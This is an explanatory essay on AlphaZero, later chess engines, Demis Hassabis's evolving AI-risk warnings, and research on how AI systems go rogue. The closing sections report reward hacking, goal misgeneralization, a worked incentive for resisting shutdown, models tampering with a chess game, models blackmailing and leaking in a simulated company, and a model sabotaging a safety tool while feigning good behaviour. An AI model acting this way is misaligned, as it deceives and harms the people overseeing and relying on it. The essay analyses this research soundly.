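Many people in computer chess thought the match unfair. ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* recalls complaints that AlphaZero had run on a "supercomputer" and that DeepMind had "crippled" Stockfish. Some people were angry about Stockfish's hash table, the memory in which a program stores positions it has already examined to avoid examining them again. ChessBase gives its size as 32 megabytes, which would have been tiny, but the preprint gives it as one gigabyte, which is still small for a program running at such speed. Both sides also had exactly one minute for every move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy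 moves and spend it on hard ones. In *Alpha Zero*, a computer-chess forum contributor called BB+ was "quite impressed by the result" but objected that the preprint omitted what hardware Stockfish had used.

DeepMind answered in the *Science* paper with a new match of 1,000 games, with three hours for each game plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading tournament for chess programs. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Silver and colleagues also played matches from common human openings and TCEC starting positions, and against both the newest development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. AlphaZero won every match, and it beat Stockfish even with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time.

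The 2018 results resolved most of the objections but also made AlphaZero's lead look smaller. Counting a draw as half a win, it had scored 64% in the first match, a lead of about 100 rating points, and 57% in the second, a lead of about 50. Longer games between strong programs produce more draws, so the change in settings may not account for the whole drop. The hardware remained hard to compare because AlphaZero used four TPUs, which Stockfish could not have used. DeepMind also ran all the matches itself and never released AlphaZero, so outsiders could not repeat them.

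Chess players were at least as interested in how AlphaZero won as in the fact that it won. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who studied thousands of its games with Natasha Regan, described how its pieces "swarm around the opponent's king with purpose and power". AlphaZero would give up material early for a long-term advantage. Before the project began, Hassabis had asked Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, whether chess programs had already reached the limit of how well anyone could play, and neither of them knew. Hassabis writes that he was "blown away" when he saw AlphaZero's games.

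### What chess engines use now

Chess programs used neural networks before AlphaZero, although ChessBase introduces it as "the first neural network program on which all modern chess engines are based". In the preprint, Silver and colleagues list several, going back to NeuroChess in 1995. One of them, Giraffe, learned by self-play and reached the standard of an international master. Its author, Matthew Lai, later joined DeepMind and worked on AlphaZero.

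Leela Chess Zero descends from AlphaZero, though not all modern engines do. Volunteers began the project in 2018 to recreate AlphaZero as free software from DeepMind's published description, and they donated computer time for the self-play games. Leela has since adopted newer kinds of network, but it still uses a large one to guide an AlphaZero-style tree search.

Stockfish's developers introduced a neural network in 2020, according to the references in *ChessQA* (2025), a test of how well language models understand chess. The network replaced only the evaluation function, and Stockfish kept the alpha-beta search that it shares with Deep Blue. A network as large as AlphaZero's would have slowed that search far too much, so Stockfish uses a much smaller design called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which the programmer Yu Nasu had invented for shogi. Its inputs record which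 pieces stand on which squares. Because a move changes only a few inputs, the program can adjust its previous calculation instead of starting again, and it runs fast enough on an ordinary processor. By early 2024 the developers had removed the last of the handwritten evaluation.

This partly weakens a claim in the AlphaZero preprint. Silver and colleagues had observed that alpha-beta programs with neural networks could not compete with those using faster, handwritten evaluation, and they saw the success of AlphaZero's search as reason to doubt that alpha-beta was the best method for chess. But from late 2020 through 2025, Stockfish won most of the top engine tournaments, usually with Leela as its closest rival. Alpha-beta turned out to work very well with a learned evaluation, as long as the network was small and fast. Both designs remain in use in 2026.

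ChessBase's claim contains some truth. AlphaZero convinced many programmers that learned evaluation could beat the handwritten kind, and Stockfish's developers have trained their networks partly on positions from Leela's games. Hassabis's description of Stockfish is also out of date. Speaking to Abram in 2026, he groups it with the "expert system brute force ones". That was a fair enough contrast with AlphaZero in 2017, when the two programs first played each other, but by 2026 Stockfish had been using a neural network for more than five years.

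### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Nobody wrote down AlphaZero's knowledge of chess, so researchers have had to look for it inside the network. McGrath and colleagues found that they could read many human ideas from its internal activity, including whether a player is in check and how much the pieces are worth, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. They could not explain most of what they found in the later layers, which are closer to the choice of a move. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a different network of grandmaster strength. That network's early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with 50% to 65% accuracy.

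In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) asked whether people could learn concepts that AlphaZero had learned and they had not. Hassabis is a co-author. The team looked for patterns of internal activity that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero's search preferred from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. To find out which concepts were worth teaching, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each one and checked whether it improved on new examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because those patterns did not distinguish AlphaZero's games clearly enough from human ones.

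One of the surviving concepts shows how hard these ideas are to put into words. In one position a grandmaster moved his bishop to a good central square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where it provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, although the detour seemed to gain nothing. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost.

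Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts, all without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
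| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. Some of the later puzzles may have been easier, and the first round may have taught the players to expect strange moves. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions between the two tests would have helped separate these explanations. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the players learned to predict the program, and perhaps not how much their own chess improved.

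The result matters outside chess because people may one day have to supervise systems that know things people don't. A LessWrong post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, discusses the method alongside research on monitoring and controlling AI systems through their internal activity. The grandmasters' results are somewhat encouraging, but they were among the best chess players in the world, and they learned only a few ideas from a program that had finished training and whose training did not reward hiding anything.

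### Surprising moves under fixed rules

Chess and Go support one part of Hassabis's worry about AI going rogue. DeepMind's researchers wrote the training method and chose the goal, but they could not predict what kind of player they would get. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting values, the networks came to prefer different replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two gave about 90% of their probability to one reply, and the other two gave nearly as much to another, though grandmasters consider the replies equally good. AlphaZero's developers also could not correct a bad move by changing one number, as Deep Blue's engineers could, because none of its millions of parameters stood for anything as simple as king safety.

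The programs surprised people only in how they won, though. Move 37 astonished people watching, but it was legal and helped win the game, which was all DeepMind had asked for. Neither program showed any sign of pursuing another goal or breaking a limit to win.

AlphaZero had almost no opportunity to do this. Its goal was fully specified, because the rules of chess define exactly when a game is won, drawn or lost, and it learned from those results instead of a stand-in score like Deep Blue's. It also had something close to the unbreakable guardrail that Hassabis wants for agents. Silver and colleagues explain in the preprint that the network could represent 4,672 possible moves, and that the program set the probability of every illegal move to zero before each turn.

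Nobody can draw up such a list for an agent that reads email, runs programs and spends money, because its useful and harmful actions often look alike until someone sees their effects. AlphaZero could only move the pieces, but some language models have cheated at chess when they had access to the computer running the game.

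## How Hassabis's warnings developed, 2010 to early 2026

Hassabis was already worrying about AI when DeepMind's programs could do little more than play old video games. In 2013 a group of Google executives flew to London to see one that had taught itself *Breakout*, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Alan Eustace, who led the visit, told TIME that in their first conversation Hassabis wanted to understand the long-term effects of AI on society before anyone had invented it. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that DeepMind had been thinking about the risks since at least its founding. Both accounts are recollections from years later, so the terms on which he sold the company are firmer evidence.

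### The conditions of the 2014 sale

Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did. One reason Hassabis gives for turning it down is that Google was "very happy to accept" DeepMind's ethical red lines as part of the deal. (Reports of the price vary. The $400 million given earlier is at the low end, TIME has some $500 million, and Whipple (2018), in *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*, has £400 million, which was then more than $600 million.)

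The best known of these red lines was a ban on military use. According to reports at the time, Google also agreed to set up an independent ethics board to enforce them. The Verge wrote in 2021 that the board's membership and powers had never been clear, and cited a report in The Economist that the board owned any AGI DeepMind might create. When TIME asked Hassabis whether the board existed, he said he couldn't confirm or deny it because it was "all confidential".

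The protections did not last. DeepMind spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure that would keep any single company from controlling its AI, but Alphabet ended the talks in 2021. The Verge reported that a council made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's future work. DeepMind also had an internal review committee under its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. TIME asked her what would happen if DeepMind's leaders disagreed with Alphabet's, or if someone crossed a red line. "We haven't had that issue yet," she said.

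In February 2025 Google deleted from its ethics website a pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance (Eadicicco and Stewart, *Google’s DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI*). Two months later, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) pointed out that Google was selling DeepMind's AI to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel, and asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to get the chance to build AGI. Hassabis didn't think so, and said that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values might not win out, and that anyone could now obtain fairly good AI models for any purpose. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he added, explaining that a project's benefits must still substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

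That answer leaves out an important difference. The 2014 condition was a ban, which applies however large the benefits look. A rule about weighing benefits against harms leaves the decision to whoever does the weighing, and by 2025 that was Google. According to a July 2026 LessWrong post, *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, later resigned after trying and failing to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. Hassabis had won his conditions just before the sale, when he had the most bargaining power. Neither DeepMind nor Alphabet ever disclosed what legal means he had to enforce them afterwards.

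### From mild concern to extinction risk

In December 2018, when AlphaZero was in the news, Whipple found Hassabis "cautiously concerned but not hyperbolic" about the dangers of AI. Hassabis said he would be much more pessimistic about the world if he didn't know AI was on the way, because people were making almost no progress on problems such as Alzheimer's disease and climate change. He told Perrigo much the same in 2025, comparing AI to the cavalry.

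His tone was sharper by November 2022, when he gave TIME an interview that was published the following January. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said, rejecting an old Facebook motto. He thought AI was close to producing tools that could deeply damage civilization, and compared some of the people building it to experimenters who don't realize they are holding dangerous material. The comparison shows that at that point he saw the danger in people mishandling AI, rather than in AI agents causing harm unsupervised.

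ChatGPT came out a few weeks after that interview. The following May, Hassabis told an audience that human-level AI might be just a few years away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*). On 30 May he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, among the other signatories. Meta's leaders did not sign.

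The statement gives no probability, no date and no account of how AI might kill everyone, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. Hassabis later said he had thought hard about it and would have liked another sentence on the benefits of AI. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the view that there was no risk.

Two months earlier he had refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He objected that only the signatories would stop, and that nobody could check whether they had. He thought a long pause could make matters worse, because chips would keep improving and far more people would be able to build powerful AI by the time it ended. At the time, there were only a few leading developers, and they all knew each other. This is a reasonable argument against pausing AI research while chip-making continues, but a weaker one against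 a pause that covers both.

### Two problems with different solutions

In 2024, Hassabis said on Google DeepMind's podcast that misuse and AI "going off the rails" needed different solutions. He did not elaborate, but according to notes a listener posted, he had discussed both problems earlier in the conversation.

Hassabis's main concern about misuse was who could get hold of a model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a customer who abuses it, but it can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download. He therefore suggested that laboratories might publish only models about a year behind their best.

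To guard against AI going rogue, Hassabis thought normal security and sandboxing (running a program in an isolated environment) would be enough for systems of intermediate ability. He thought they would not contain an AGI smarter than its makers, and that nobody yet knew what would. He hoped better ideas would come in time, perhaps with AI systems monitoring their successors. He most wanted to test for the ability to deceive, because developers cannot trust any other safety test if the model can deceive them. This was more specific than anything he told Abram two years later.

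In 2025 he began to put more weight on agents. That February, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he connected them with misuse, because a system that can do more for its owner can also do more for a criminal. By April he was also connecting them with loss of control, telling Perrigo that as AI became "more autonomous, more agent-based", developers would need guardrails that even highly capable, self-improving systems could not move. In a June CNN interview, written up by Eadicicco and Stewart, he again named misuse and the lack of guardrails on autonomous AI as his main worries. He put both ahead of job losses, although Amodei had warned a week earlier that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs.

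Throughout these years Hassabis placed himself between those who dismiss the danger and those who think disaster is likely. Perrigo asked him whether AI systems would seek power and escape human control by default, or only in an unlikely worst case. Hassabis thought the answer was "somewhere in the middle". He said very smart people held both views, so nobody knew enough to quantify the risk. He thought controlling AI might be much easier than expected, but still considered the risk significant.

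Hassabis's reasoning supports more research, but it does not show that the risk is moderate. If half the engineers who inspect a bridge expect it to collapse and the other half think it is sound, the obvious response is to close it until they find out who is right. Hassabis wants more research into the risk, but AI companies, including his own, have continued to build and release AI systems in the meantime.

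### Davos and Delhi

On stage at Davos, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked Hassabis and Amodei whether they worried more about a malign AI now that models had shown they could deceive. Amodei said his company had documented more and more bad behaviour in its models and was trying to address it. Hassabis, whom she also asked about the benefits of AI, did not mention deception, though in 2024 he had put it at the top of his list of things to test for.

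He called technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space", but said it would be much harder to make AI safe if separate projects were racing each other, as they already were. To create that time and space, he wanted countries to agree on minimum safety standards for releasing AI systems, and he would have liked progress to be slightly slower than even he predicted.

He repeated his two warnings more urgently in February at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. In a BBC interview, he called for research into the threats from AI "to be done urgently" (Malay Mail, 2026) and for "smart regulation" of "the real risks" (MyJoyOnline). Mugglehead's *Google DeepMind CEO warns of peril should we lose control* (2026) describes a growing danger of unintended actions as autonomous systems become smarter and more independent.

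The politics were against him. In Paris a year earlier, the United States and Britain had refused to sign a summit statement on AI, even though it contained no enforceable commitments. In Delhi, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI and warned against "bureaucracies and centralised control". Hassabis had said in June 2025, in ABS-CBN's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'*, that the geopolitical situation made cooperation hard. He told CNN that month that he hoped the need for an agreement would become clearer as AI grew more sophisticated. He may be right, but governments that wait until then will have less time to act.

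### How far his forecast for AGI has moved

There is little evidence that Hassabis now expects AGI much sooner than he used to, even though his warnings have grown more urgent. In The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he recalls that his co-founder Shane Legg predicted in 2010 that it would take 20 years, and adds, "I think we're pretty much on track."

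| When | Forecast | Implied date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 20 years (Legg) | About 2030 | The Decoder |
| May 2023 | Could be just a few years | Mid to late 2020s | Bove |
| 2024 | Would not be surprised if it came in the next decade | By about 2034 | Podcast notes |
| Early 2025 | 50% chance by the end of the decade | By 2030 | World Economic Forum |
| April 2025 | Maybe five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Perrigo |
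| January 2026 | "Same kind of timeline"; also five to ten years | By 2030, or 2031 to 2036 | World Economic Forum |
| Spring 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | By 2031 | The Decoder |

These statements are hard to compare exactly, because a 50% chance is a firmer claim than not being surprised. Hassabis also said "five to ten years" twice, nine months apart, which makes the second forecast nine months later if he meant it literally. He sounded more confident by spring 2026, but most of his forecasts fall around 2030 or a few years after it. In 2010 DeepMind had 20 years to learn how to control AGI, but by early 2026 it had about four or five, with much of the work still to do. At Davos, Amodei gave a shorter forecast, that AI might be better than people at everything in one or two years, but he said he preferred Hassabis's timeline.

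### The slower path he wanted

Hassabis had proposed a joint scientific project modelled on CERN before he described one to Abram. On the 2024 podcast he recommended a "CERN for AI" for the last few years before AGI, when he thought safety would matter most. The countries involved would work out which designs were safe, and then different people and nations could have their own systems built to those designs. In the version he described to Abram, the project would start much earlier, and reaching AGI would take a decade or two longer.

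AlphaFold is Hassabis's best argument for relying on narrow tools while people wait. By 2022 it had predicted the structures of nearly all known proteins. DeepMind made the technology freely available and said scientists were using it in work on malaria vaccines, antibiotic resistance and plastic pollution. AlphaFold cannot send an email or spend money, so it could do very little if it went rogue. At Davos he said the industry was not doing enough work of this kind.

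Hassabis has said since 2018 that the world badly needs AI. If he is right, people who might have been cured would die during the slow path's extra ten or twenty years. He seems to think that narrow tools would have brought enough of the benefits in the meantime, but AlphaFold is only one success, and he has not estimated how much of medicine or energy research similar tools could advance. His argument against a long pause also applies to the slow path, because chips would have kept improving during those years, making it easier for someone outside the project to build AGI first.

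Hassabis admitted to Perrigo in 2025 that language had gone further on its own than he might have thought possible, which was one of the reasons he later gave Abram for the plan's failure. The surprise was a particular problem for DeepMind, which had concentrated on learning through games, the approach that led to AlphaZero, while OpenAI had put much of its effort into training neural networks on huge quantities of internet data.

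He also dates the commercial race from ChatGPT, which is too late. According to a February profile in Fortune (2026), Google's purchase of DeepMind scared Elon Musk into starting a rival laboratory, OpenAI, with Altman. Microsoft later invested $1 billion in it. ChatGPT made the competition far more intense, but the two laboratories were already rivals backed by giant companies, partly because Hassabis had decided to sell DeepMind.

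### Warning about a race while running in it

At the end of the Davos session, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AGI would take her two guests a little longer. Hassabis agreed that this would be better for the world, and she replied, "Well, you guys could do something about that."

Her remark sums up the most common charge against Hassabis, that he takes part in the race he warns about. Earlier in the same session he had called Google DeepMind the "engine room" of Google and said it was getting used to putting its models into products "more and more quickly". He responded to ChatGPT's release by saying "This is war", according to an April article in Fortune (2026). In 2018 he had told Whipple that selling to Google let him stay behind the scenes and get on with his science. By January 2026, in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, he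 was talking about "the era of full commercialization".

The best evidence for the charge dates from early 2022, before ChatGPT, when DeepMind published research known as Chinchilla. It showed that many leading AI models had been trained inefficiently and how developers could get more capability from the same computing power. Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing would be unethical, because less scrupulous companies might use the method to release more powerful models without firm guardrails. DeepMind went ahead, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". If others did know, publication may have made little difference, but any laboratory can give that reason for publishing almost anything. Commercial pressure does not explain the decision well, since the paper helped DeepMind's competitors.

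Some evidence supports the other side. When ChatGPT came out, DeepMind had its own chatbot, Sparrow, but was holding it back while working on features such as citing sources. Hassabis also told TIME that the industry might soon have to stop publishing its findings so openly.

Hassabis's usual defence is that he has to deal with the world as he finds it, and that no company can slow the race alone. In Delhi, he said DeepMind had an important role but was only one player, according to the BBC's *Urgent research needed to tackle AI threats, says Google AI boss*. He had said in January that even a pause by the whole West would be useless unless the rest of the world agreed to some minimum standards. Amodei made a similar argument about China at Davos. He wanted to stop China from buying advanced American chips. Without them, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was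 "very confident" that they could work it out.

The defence is a good reason for Hassabis not to quit. If Google DeepMind stopped tomorrow, its rivals would carry on, and he would have less influence over them and over governments. It is a weaker excuse for the choices he made while he stayed, such as publishing Chinchilla or defending the end of the weapons pledge. How he used his influence also matters. For years he called for international cooperation but, as Axios observed, had no specific recipe for it. He published a detailed plan for testing frontier models only in July 2026.

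Hassabis appears to accept part of the criticism. He told Fortune that he had a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI safely "over the line" mattered much more than the commercial race. He also told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026).

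## How an AI system can go rogue: mechanisms and experiments up to early 2026

Hassabis told Abram what a safe agent must do, but didn't explain how an agent might fail to do it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published about a year earlier, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at his laboratory traced misalignment to two sources. Developers may write down the wrong goal, or the system may learn a different goal from the one they wrote down. A misaligned system that plans well may also have a reason to hide what it is doing or to resist correction.

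### Goals written down wrongly

Hassabis wants developers to specify goals clearly. In practice, they usually train a system to get a high score on something that is easier to measure than what they want. Specification gaming means satisfying a goal as literally stated, but in a way its author did not want. Researchers call it reward hacking when it happens in training.

Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes code for a company. Human programmers review each change it proposes, and training rewards the system for how many of its changes the company puts into use. The company wants good code, and the number of changes used is only a proxy for that. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each accepted change gains the company 5 points and each hidden fault later loses it 20.

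| How the system works | Changes accepted in a week (its reward) | Hidden faults | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 2 | 0 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Skilled and careful | 9 | 0 | 9 × 5 = 45 |
| Skilled and hasty, with tests that are easy to pass | 24 | 8 | 24 × 5 − 8 × 20 = −40 |

Early in training, the system learns to code, and its reward and its value to the company rise together. The developers therefore have good reason to trust the reward. If the system then learns to work hastily, its reward rises from 9 to 24 while the company ends up 85 points worse off. Training keeps reinforcing hasty work because the hidden faults don't affect the reward. Subtracting points for faults works only for the faults that reviewers find.

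Deep Blue had a milder form of this problem, since it maximized a score that its engineers hoped would correlate with winning. Chatbots have it too. In one test that Shah and colleagues describe, users told a model whether they liked an argument and asked it to comment on the argument. The model's verdict agreed with theirs 80% of the time. It may have learned this from human raters, who tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with.

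### Goals learned wrongly

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its reward is specified correctly. *Goal Misgeneralization*, an earlier DeepMind paper by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), described an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated world, in an order that changed from game to game. The agent gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one, as the researchers intended. During training, a second program that knew the order moved through the same world, and the agent learned to follow it.

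The researchers then swapped this guide for one that always took the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, steering skilfully around obstacles while losing more and more reward, although it could observe the losses as they happened. Throughout training, following the guide and visiting the spheres in the right order had led to the same behaviour, so both goals had earned the same rewards. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

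This kind of failure differs from ordinary incompetence. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and lost almost nothing. When it followed the bad guide, it did much worse than if it had done nothing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses this distinction to argue that making a system better at planning can increase the harm if it has learned the wrong goal.

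The researchers say a system has a goal if its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, even if nothing inside it represents the goal or resembles a desire. By that standard, even a language model can misgeneralize. DeepMind showed a model called Gopher ten sums that each contained two unknown numbers, which it had to ask for before answering. When it was then given 6 + 2, which had no unknowns, it still asked what 6 was.

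More varied training can help. In another of the team's games, agents collected apples for reward and picked up shields to protect themselves from monsters. One agent trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer games, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, while an agent trained on 100-step games switched to apples. But the researchers knew which situation was missing from the first agent's training, which the makers of a general-purpose agent often won't know. AlphaZero barely faced this problem because it played matches of the same game it had trained on.

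### Reasons to deceive and to resist

Training can reward concealment without anyone intending it. In the 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues imagine a system that trades shares. It gains reward for making money and loses reward when its developers catch it using inside information. The developers want the penalty to teach it not to commit fraud. But undetected fraud still earns reward, so the system may learn to hide its fraud instead. The developers would see the same fall in detected cases whether the system had stopped committing fraud or learned to hide it.

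Resistance to correction could come from almost any goal. Let V be how much a plan would achieve, by the system's own measure, and p the chance that people will stop it. If a stopped plan achieves nothing, the system can expect

(1 − p) × V

Suppose an AI system gets value V from achieving its goal and nothing if people stop it, which they do with probability p. Its expected value is (1 − p)V. If it could prevent people from stopping it, at a loss of c, it could expect V − c, which is better whenever p × V is greater than c. With V = 100 and p = 0.2, it gains from resisting whenever c is below 20. The result is the same whether V measures flights booked, money made or patients cured. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar argument and applies it to goal misgeneralization: even if a developer specifies a goal in terms of human welfare, the system may learn a version of it in which a human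 veto counts as a loss.

The calculation describes an incentive, and a system may not act on it. To do so, the system would have to know that people could stop it and be able to plan around them, and its goal would have to extend beyond the current task. The consequences of getting caught might also deter it. A system that cares about leaving people in charge would gain nothing by resisting them, because it would place no value on a plan carried out against their wishes. To build such a system, developers would have to specify that goal correctly and make sure the system learned it.

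DeepMind's researchers worry most about what they call deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't want, and deliberately takes power away from people to achieve it. Such a system behaves well during tests because failing them would get in its way. Shah and colleagues thought the necessary planning ability was very likely to arrive, and that specification gaming was already common. They were much less sure that a system would develop a harmful long-term goal through misgeneralization, rating this anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and as of April 2025 they had not seen it happen. That month, Hassabis similarly placed the risk of power-seeking AI "somewhere in the middle".

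### Language models that cheated at chess

Some language models have tampered with a chess game to avoid losing it. In early 2025 Palisade Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told seven models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine they had no realistic hope of beating by playing chess. Each model had access to a computer for entering its moves and a text scratchpad for working out what to do next.

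Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each model, according to TIME (2025). OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of them, and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of its trials. In one losing game it wrote on its scratchpad that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly". It then altered the stored position to put itself far ahead, and Stockfish resigned.

The other five models did not try to cheat without a hint. Klein reports in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never cheated at first, but cheated more than two thirds of the time after the researchers told them that Stockfish was "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion". Klein also noticed that the replacement position printed in Palisade's paper is a draw, because White's king can take Black's queen.

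The percentages are rough. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that developers change their models without telling anyone, so a later test might give different results. In preliminary trials, which the team left out of its final figures, o1-preview had cheated more often. Two newer OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, did not cheat. OpenAI may have made them more trustworthy in general or only blocked this kind of cheating.

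Ladish suspects the models' training was responsible. Both o1-preview and R1 had undergone extensive reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that DeepMind used for AlphaGo. He told TIME that rewarding models for solving hard problems trains them "to be relentless". AlphaZero pursued wins just as relentlessly, but it could only output moves, and its program ruled out illegal ones. Palisade's models could also run commands on the computer. They needed some such access to play at all, just as an agent needs access to email to answer it.

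David Joerg of Chess.com told Klein that AI isn't malicious, only "extremely literal", and that people who want it to follow their rules must say exactly what the rules are. He has a point, because this experiment is better evidence of specification gaming than of a model breaking a limit that someone had set. But o1-preview had distinguished between winning and winning fairly before it tampered with the game, so it had not simply overlooked the unwritten rule. Nor can anyone write down every rule that a decent assistant would take for granted. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) quotes the researchers as saying of the *Terminator* films' rogue AI that "we are not there yet", though they feared that companies were deploying AI faster than they could make it safe.

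### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib 2025) describes the set-up. The researchers told each of 16 models from several companies that it was working as an email agent for a business. In many runs they also gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The emails it read showed that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut the model down and replace it. In some versions, other emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change his mind.

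Most of the leading models tried to blackmail him. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports rates of 96% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

In a second scenario, nobody threatened the models. Their company had changed direction, which conflicted with the goal they had been working towards, and an apparent competitor asked for confidential plans. The researchers made clear that leaking the plans would not improve the model's position. All 16 models leaked them at least some of the time, at rates from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for several others. In a third scenario, Kyle was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. The models did so about 60% of the time on average, according to Salib, although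 Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

In the control runs, the researchers removed the threat of replacement and the conflict between goals. The models then did not blackmail anyone, and only one leaked information, once in a hundred samples. Access to damaging emails was therefore not enough to produce the behaviour. A conflicting goal was not necessary either, because the models still misbehaved at high rates when they had no explicit goal and were told that their replacement would share all their aims. In one such case, Claude Opus 4 reasoned that it could not verify this claim.

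Anthropic stressed how artificial the experiments were. It had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", while a real workplace would usually offer other options, such as raising an objection. The company called the oxygen scenario "extremely contrived".

### Cheating that spread

Another Anthropic experiment from 2025 began with a much smaller offence, cheating on programming tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how researchers gave a model hints about cheating, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be well behaved, though they hadn't trained it to do any of these things.

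The researchers then asked the model to help write code for their safety study, and it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. When they tried to correct the model with further training based on human ratings, it behaved well in conversation but stayed misaligned when programming, so testing it only by chatting would not have revealed the problem.

When the researchers strictly warned the model against cheating during training, it became more misaligned, but when they told it that cheating was allowed, its other bad behaviour mostly disappeared. This is probably because a model rewarded for cheating despite a warning learns that breaking rules is worthwhile, while a model with permission learns only a trick for passing tests. Anthropic now gives this kind of permission when it trains Claude, in case some cheating goes unnoticed.

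The result combines the two mechanisms DeepMind's researchers describe. The reward was wrong because it reinforced cheating, and the model then generalized from cheating to sabotage. The result also complicates Hassabis's demand for clear instructions. The warning was clear, but the model learned from rewards that contradicted it. The experiment's main limit is that the hints ensured the model would find ways to cheat, so the study is weak evidence of how often an ordinary model would start cheating without them.

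### How much the scenarios prove

Critics say that researchers invent scenarios in which misbehaviour is almost the only option, then report the misbehaviour as a discovery. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argued that the ape researchers had read human traits into animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they urged people who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

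The warning applies most clearly to the quotations that made these studies famous. In one blackmail run, Claude Opus 4 wrote that "self-preservation is critical", which sounds like fear of death but could equally be a line from one of the many stories about rogue computers in its training data. The percentages and control runs are harder to dismiss because they show that particular changes to a scenario changed what the models did, whatever the models were or weren't thinking. Salib similarly calls the behaviour purposeful only in the sense a behaviourist would accept.

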